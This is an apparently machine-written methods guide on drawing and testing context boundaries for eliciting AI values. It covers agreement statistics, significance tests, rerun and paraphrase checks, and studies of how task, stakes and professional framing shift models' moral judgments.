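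The wording of the prompt also changed the findings about users. When a model listed only values that users stated explicitly, it found at least one in 45.1% of conversations. With a different prompt that also counted values users strongly implied, the figure was 64.3%.

Simpson's paradox could also affect the results. For privacy reasons, the system could normally compare only two features at a time, such as Claude's values and the task. Claude often repeats users' values back to them (in 20.1% of the supportive conversations where the user expressed one). A value could therefore be common in a task because the people who bring that task tend to mention it, rather than because of the task itself. Separating these explanations would require comparing users with the same values across tasks. Huang and colleagues did combine three features in a second sample, but they used Claude's values,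 users' values and whether Claude supported or resisted them, so that sample can't be used to separate the two explanations.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which examines how models assign fault in moral disputes, starts from the list of values in *Values in the Wild*. Its researchers narrowed the list because the original definition of a value was too broad for that question, and they stress that the list comes from a single family of models.

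Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured what happens when the categories change. Training a model to follow one value often affects how well it follows others. They trained four models on 49 values, one value at a time, using two training methods, and tested the effects on 66 values. Similarity in a model's internal activity when it applied the values predicted these effects much better than similarity between the values' written descriptions, which hardly predicted them (correlations of 0.45 and 0.05).

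Regrouping the 266 values from *Values in the Wild* by internal activity produced four categories, named attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. Each taxonomy was scored on how similar the training effects were for values in the same category, measured in standard deviations above random groupings of the same sizes. The new categories scored 2.61. The original domains scored 0.95, which by this measure is not much better than chance.

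That is a serious weakness if a developer wants to know which values will change together in training. It matters less to someone who wants a readable list of the values Claude expressed, which was the original purpose. The criticism doesn't affect the findings about tasks, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from individual labels. Moving "healthy boundaries" to another domain wouldn't change how often Claude mentioned it in relationship advice, but merging it with "mutual respect" would.

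## Testing and revising the boundaries

After defining its contexts, a team should first check whether people can apply the descriptions consistently. Votes on a description mean little if readers disagree about which messages it covers. The team can then check whether the contexts are stable, whether judgments differ within them, and whether other reasonable boundaries would change the winners.

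### Do people assign messages to the same contexts?

Two people sort the same sample of messages without seeing each other's answers. The sample should include messages near the boundaries, because easy ones make agreement look better than it is.

Suppose Ana and Ben each sort the same six messages into contexts. The messages are about a boy who refuses to do his homework, a boy who won't practise the violin, a boy who stopped doing homework when his grandfather died, a boy who hasn't slept since a death, a grieving widow, and a student whose mother has died. Ana puts the first three in one context and the last three in another. Ben does the same, except that he puts the third message with the last three.

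To measure how closely the two groupings match, the team can calculate the adjusted Rand index:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

Out of N pairs of messages, Ana puts A pairs in the same group and Ben puts B. S is the number of pairs that both people put in the same group. M is the average of A and B, and E = AB/N is the value of S expected by chance for groups of these sizes.

Here A = 3 + 3 = 6, B = 1 + 6 = 7 and N = 15, so E = 2.8 and M = 6.5. Both people put the first two messages together and the last three together, so S = 1 + 3 = 4. The index is 1.2/3.7, or about 0.32, although they disagree about only one message. With 60 messages in two groups of 30, one such disagreement gives 0.93, so the team needs a fairly large sample.

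The index ignores the names of the groups, which makes it suitable for comparing two clusterings. If people choose from a list of named contexts, Cohen's kappa is more direct:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of messages on which they agree and p_e is the share to expect by chance. The correction matters when one label is very common. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, a test of how language models apply professional duties, used three of the tested models to grade all the answers. Two of the graders agreed on 90.8% of the grades, but kappa was only 0.45 because most answers received the same grade. If contexts overlap, the team can calculate kappa separately for each one, with "applies" and "doesn't apply" as the labels.

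When agreement is low, the team needs to know what people disagree about. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which people write policies by discussing and voting on concrete cases, which helps them see whether they disagree about a policy's wording or about how to handle the cases. The team could ask Ana and Ben what they would tell the parent of the third boy. If both would let him rest, they have only read the description differently, and better wording will fix that. If Ana would still encourage his curiosity, participants need to vote on his case.

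High agreement shows only that the descriptions are clear. Descriptions based on topic would probably produce high agreement even where topic is the wrong boundary.

### Do the contexts survive a rerun?

Next, the team repeats the clustering with different random starts and calculates the adjusted Rand index for each pair of runs. If a language model assigns the messages, the team should repeat that step too. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to predict which emoji went with a tweet. Even at a setting meant to reduce randomness, the models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions over five runs.

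The team should also reword the messages. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a useful set of changes, which a model made to posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The changes include removing a sentence, altering a trivial detail, retelling the story in the third person, and adding a remark meant to shift the blame. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and judged that all kept the core conflict, though only 94% passed every check. People should review the altered messages because a program that shortens "Should I get a divorce? My husband hits me" could easily delete the crucial second sentence.

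A message that moves between contexts does no harm if the same value wins in both. If different values win, someone should read the message before the team counts votes on it in either context.

Stability doesn't show that an assignment is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that on the emoji task both models repeated their most common answer far more often than that answer was right. A model could also consistently but wrongly group the bereaved boy with the reluctant ones.

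### Do judgments differ within a context?

Suppose the context is "When helping a parent motivate a reluctant child", and participants vote between "Igniting Curiosity" and "Protecting Rest". In invented results, curiosity gets 27 of 30 votes when the child is merely reluctant and 9 of 30 when he is grieving. The team can test the difference with

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes, and p is the overall share. Here p = 36/60 = 0.6, so z = 0.6/√(0.24 × 2/30), or about 4.7. If curiosity had instead received 9 of 10 votes and 3 of 10, the gap would be the same 60 points but z would be only about 2.7.

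For one comparison planned in advance, z only has to be above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. Both results pass this test. But a team that compares every pair among 20 situations makes 190 comparisons, and should expect nine or ten to pass even if no two situations differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold to about 3.65. Only the result with 30 votes on each side still justifies a split. About 18 votes on each side would have been enough for a gap this large.

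The formula also overstates the evidence for a difference when there are very few votes. For 9 of 10 votes against 3 of 10, it gives a 0.6% probability that a gap at least this large would arise by chance. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements of the votes directly, gives 2%.

Both tests assume that different people voted in the two halves. If the same people voted in both, the team should use McNemar's test, which counts only those who changed their vote. If 40 people switch from curiosity to rest and 10 switch the other way, z = (40 − 10)/√(40 + 10), or about 4.2.

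#### A failed test does not prove sameness

If curiosity gets 6 of 10 votes in both halves, z is zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap in support between the halves runs from about −43 to +43 percentage points. True support could be 80% in one half and 40% in the other, in which case a different value should win in each half. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about 185 votes in each half.

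Before merging two contexts, the team should decide how large a difference it would accept, and merge them only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. The Bonferroni correction makes it even less safe to merge contexts because of a nonsignificant result, since its stricter threshold misses more real differences. If a mistake could get someone hurt, as with messages about a violent partner, the team should keep the contexts separate without waiting for a significant result.

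### Would other boundaries change the winners?

For the last check, the team lists a few other defensible sets of boundaries, ideally before seeing how they affect the winners. It then recounts the votes under each set.

In the earlier example with nine situations, where value A had 34 of the 90 votes, B wins situations 7, 8 and 9 under all four groupings. A wins situations 1 to 4 under two groupings and situations 5 and 6 under only one. The choice of boundaries therefore changes the winner only in the first six situations. For those, the team should collect more votes on the situations themselves or report that the winner depends on the grouping.

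Leaving out one part of the data at a time is a simpler version of this check. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that models scored 2.5 points lower on exceptions to professional rules than on ordinary cases. When they removed each of their ten scenario templates in turn, the result ranged from 5.7 points lower to 1.2 points higher. They sensibly did not treat the 2.5-point gap as a general result.

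### Changing one feature at a time

If judgments differ within a context, the team still has to find out which feature causes the difference. It can run the earlier drafting test with participants, changing one fact at a time and asking them to vote again.

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed an early method for doing this at scale. They collected 33 legal questions that people might ask a chatbot, many of them from Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks for a legal strategy. In six workshops, twenty legal experts discussed which kinds of reply would be appropriate, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and which facts affected their choice. For the game company, these facts included where it operated, whether children played its games, and whether its advertisers also collected data.

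GPT-4 then wrote new versions of a question along one of these dimensions. For the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data in the first version, collect it for themselves in the second, and share it with the company in the third. A setting controls how many versions the model writes, and so how much each differs from the next. Members of the public then rate how appropriate and how harmful each type of reply would be. The paper describes this stage without reporting any ratings, so it shows how to produce the variations but not whether they can be used to find the right boundaries.

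The team can find where a numerical feature such as age changes the result without testing every value. Suppose discipline wins the vote when a girl who refuses to do homework is ten, and respect for her choice wins when she is twenty-two. The team can try sixteen next, then nineteen or thirteen depending on the result, and keep halving the gap. This places the change between two neighbouring ages using at most six versions of the message instead of thirteen. The method works only if the winner changes once. Support will probably shift gradually, so it is more honest to report a range of ages where the vote is close than a single cutoff.

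Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination. A phone reminder may be good advice for a mother who forgets her heart pills and lives alone, or for one who could be harmed by a double dose but has someone at home to count the pills. But if she lives alone and a double dose would be dangerous, the reminder could be bad advice, because it might lead her to take the pills twice. Ten yes-or-no features allow 10 single changes, 45 pairs of changes and 1,024 combinations in total, so the team has to choose which combinations to test.

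#### Who chooses the features?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that if experts choose the dimensions, the method explores only the differences they already consider important. It proposes that the public deliberate about principles such as fairness, a model generate possible applications, and people then judge whether each is an example of the principle and explain why. Cases where people with different principles reach the same answer could then guide the model.

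Feng and colleagues let crowd workers change the dimension and edit the cases, which is a good way to find features that experts overlook. But the objection to relying on experts is a little too strong, because they also know things that the public may not, such as that privacy law varies from state to state. The team should take suggestions from both groups and ask participants which missing fact would have changed their vote.

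Two other papers describe ways to use a collection of judged cases. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) divides a decision into finding past cases, choosing which ones count as precedents, and reaching a judgment, using either people or a language model. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses a model to extract the relevant factors and a formal procedure to reason from them. On made-up credit card applications, this method beat a single prompt only when the new case contained many factors. So when several features matter at once, recording them explicitly is probably safer than giving a model all the old cases and relying on it to find the pattern.

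### Contexts that change behaviour and contexts that should

A change in a message may affect what a model does without justifying a different response. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested this by separating changes that alter a professional duty from those that don't. They looked at honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security.

The same value can require different things in these fields. Doctors must normally tell patients the truth, but may withhold it for a time if they believe that hearing it would itself cause serious harm and they have consulted a colleague. Lawyers owe honesty first to the court and have no equivalent duty to volunteer bad news to a client. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote 107 scenarios based on such rules and their exceptions, which they took from 24 professional codes and similar documents.

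Twelve models answered each scenario ten times. They were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Command A, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, four Llama models and two Gemma models, so the test left out the leading developers' strongest systems. On average, the models scored 95.9% for recommending the action the documents supported. Scores for each combination of value and profession ranged from 90.6% for medical confidentiality to 99.4% for honesty in finance.

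The stated reasons were much less uniform. Only 46.1% of the answers cited the right professional framework, and the figure for individual models ranged from 25.6% to 76.9%. Many of the other answers appealed to a general value such as honesty. A model that reaches the right answer from a general value may fail when a professional rule departs from that value, although the reason a model states is not always why it gave the answer.

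A second experiment used 144 scenarios to vary features that did not change the duty.

| Feature | Score in each version | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Profession named, or only implied | 89.1%, 88.1% | 1.0 points |
| Model decides, or advises | 89.0%, 88.1% | 0.9 points |
| High stakes, or low stakes | 93.7%, 83.4% | 10.3 points |

The average for stakes hides large changes. Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% on medical honesty when the stakes were high and 8.8% when they were low, although the doctor owed the patient the truth in both versions. With medical confidentiality, ten of the twelve models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. In both cases, more serious consequences probably made the models more willing to disclose information, which raised scores when the duty was to tell the patient and lowered them when it was to keep a secret.

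The overall effect of stakes is fairly secure, since it stayed between 9.2 and 11.3 points whichever of the three grading models Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used. The result for secrets that protect an institution is not secure, because the combined grades showed a drop from 88.2% at high stakes to 9.9% at low stakes, but one grader found no drop. No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the reference answers, and most of the documents came from British, American and international bodies.

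#### The task around the question

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The questions came from two earlier studies, one that ranked countries on traits such as beauty and democracy, and one that measured how much models valued outcomes such as saving a life or receiving money.

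For the country rankings, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons. On one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the prompts made a difference in only 10% of comparisons, and changing the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, made a difference in only 5%. A team that checks only paraphrases could therefore wrongly conclude that a model's values are stable.

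The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks (average rank correlation 0.96), but 60.8% of the outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks.

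Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to a life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure probably exaggerates the effect of the task, because the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if the task had no effect. Rates from two tasks typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

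These effects are larger than the tiny effects of role and profession in the other study, probably because the professional scenarios mostly had a documented answer, while many of the country questions were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes". The surrounding task has less influence on the answer when a clear rule exists, but most value elicitation is about cases without one.

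Neither finding implies that a designer should create a context for each task. A video script may reasonably praise a different country's culture than a news article does, but the ranking of countries by life expectancy shouldn't depend on the format, and it is hard to see why the worth of a human life should. The first study used professional codes to determine what should matter, but value elicitation has to rely on participants' judgments, so the team should compare those judgments with the model's behaviour.

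| | The model's choice changes | The model's choice stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' ranking changes | Use two contexts, and check that the model changes in the same direction | Use two contexts, and correct the model |
| Participants' ranking stays the same | Keep one context, and correct the model | Keep one context |

Participants' votes can also change for poor reasons. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features that psychologists have found to shift people's moral judgments, including how an outcome is framed and how emotionally vivid it is. A more moving account of the same boy's grief could win votes for rest without adding any facts. The team can show participants both versions side by side and ask whether the difference should matter. If most say no, the difference should not become a boundary.

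### A procedure for revising contexts

Contexts and values depend on each other, so a team that redraws boundaries after every vote may end up reacting to noise. It is better to keep one numbered version of the boundaries in use, record problems, and revise on a schedule, except when a safety problem is urgent.

| Decision | When to make it |
|---|---|
| Split a context | The winner differs between the halves, the gap passes the corrected threshold, new votes confirm it, and people on both sides accept the reason |
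| Merge two contexts | The winner is the same, the confidence interval excludes any gap that matters, and one neutral description covers both |
| Leave a scenario unassigned | No description fits, or careful readers still disagree after a rewrite and the possible contexts have different winners |

The team needs the new votes because the largest gap among many is usually partly due to chance, so the votes that suggested a split will tend to exaggerate the gap. For unassigned messages, Feng and colleagues suggest adding questions without a close precedent to the collection as new cases. When several unassigned messages seem to call for the same advice, the team can draft a context for them and put it to a vote.

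#### Which old judgments remain valid

When a context is split, the team can move each vote on a particular message to whichever new context contains that message, because the vote is still evidence about it. If a participant saw only the old description, the team can't tell which new context they had in mind. Those votes shouldn't count directly in either new context, but they can inform a broader parent context through partial pooling.

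After merging contexts, the team should give each situation the same weight for every card. Adding up the old totals can reverse the result if the cards had unequal exposure (Simpson's paradox). The team should also ask some participants to vote on the new description, whether it comes from a merge or from a rewrite meant to cover the same messages. If the new votes differ clearly from the old ones, the wording changed the question, and the old votes apply only to the old version.

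The team must then recalculate the winners in every context that gained or lost votes. In a moral graph, one missing edge can change the ranking of values that the edge didn't connect.

#### What to record

An auditor needs enough information to reverse a change and see what difference it made. For the split between reluctant and grieving children, an invented record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
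|---|---|
| Old context | When helping a parent motivate a reluctant child (version 3) |
| New contexts | When helping a parent motivate a child who could do the work but doesn't want to; when helping a parent whose child is struggling after a loss |
| Reason, written before the new votes | A grieving child may be unable to do the work |
| First votes for curiosity | 27 of 30; 9 of 30 |
| New votes for curiosity | 25 of 30; 11 of 30 |
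| Comparisons made | 190 |
| Rejected alternative | A split by the child's age, which participants said should not matter |
| Winner before | Curiosity in both situations |
| Winner after | Curiosity for reluctance, rest for grief |
| Old votes | 60 moved with their messages; 14 on the description alone set aside |
| Unassigned | A boy who already refused to do homework before his grandfather died |

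The team should also keep the full text of each message and description that participants saw, the names, versions, prompts and settings of the models it used, and the name of whoever approved the change. Recording the rejected alternatives and the number of comparisons is especially important. Without them, a team could try dozens of boundaries and publish the one that favours the value it prefers, and an auditor couldn't tell from the record.
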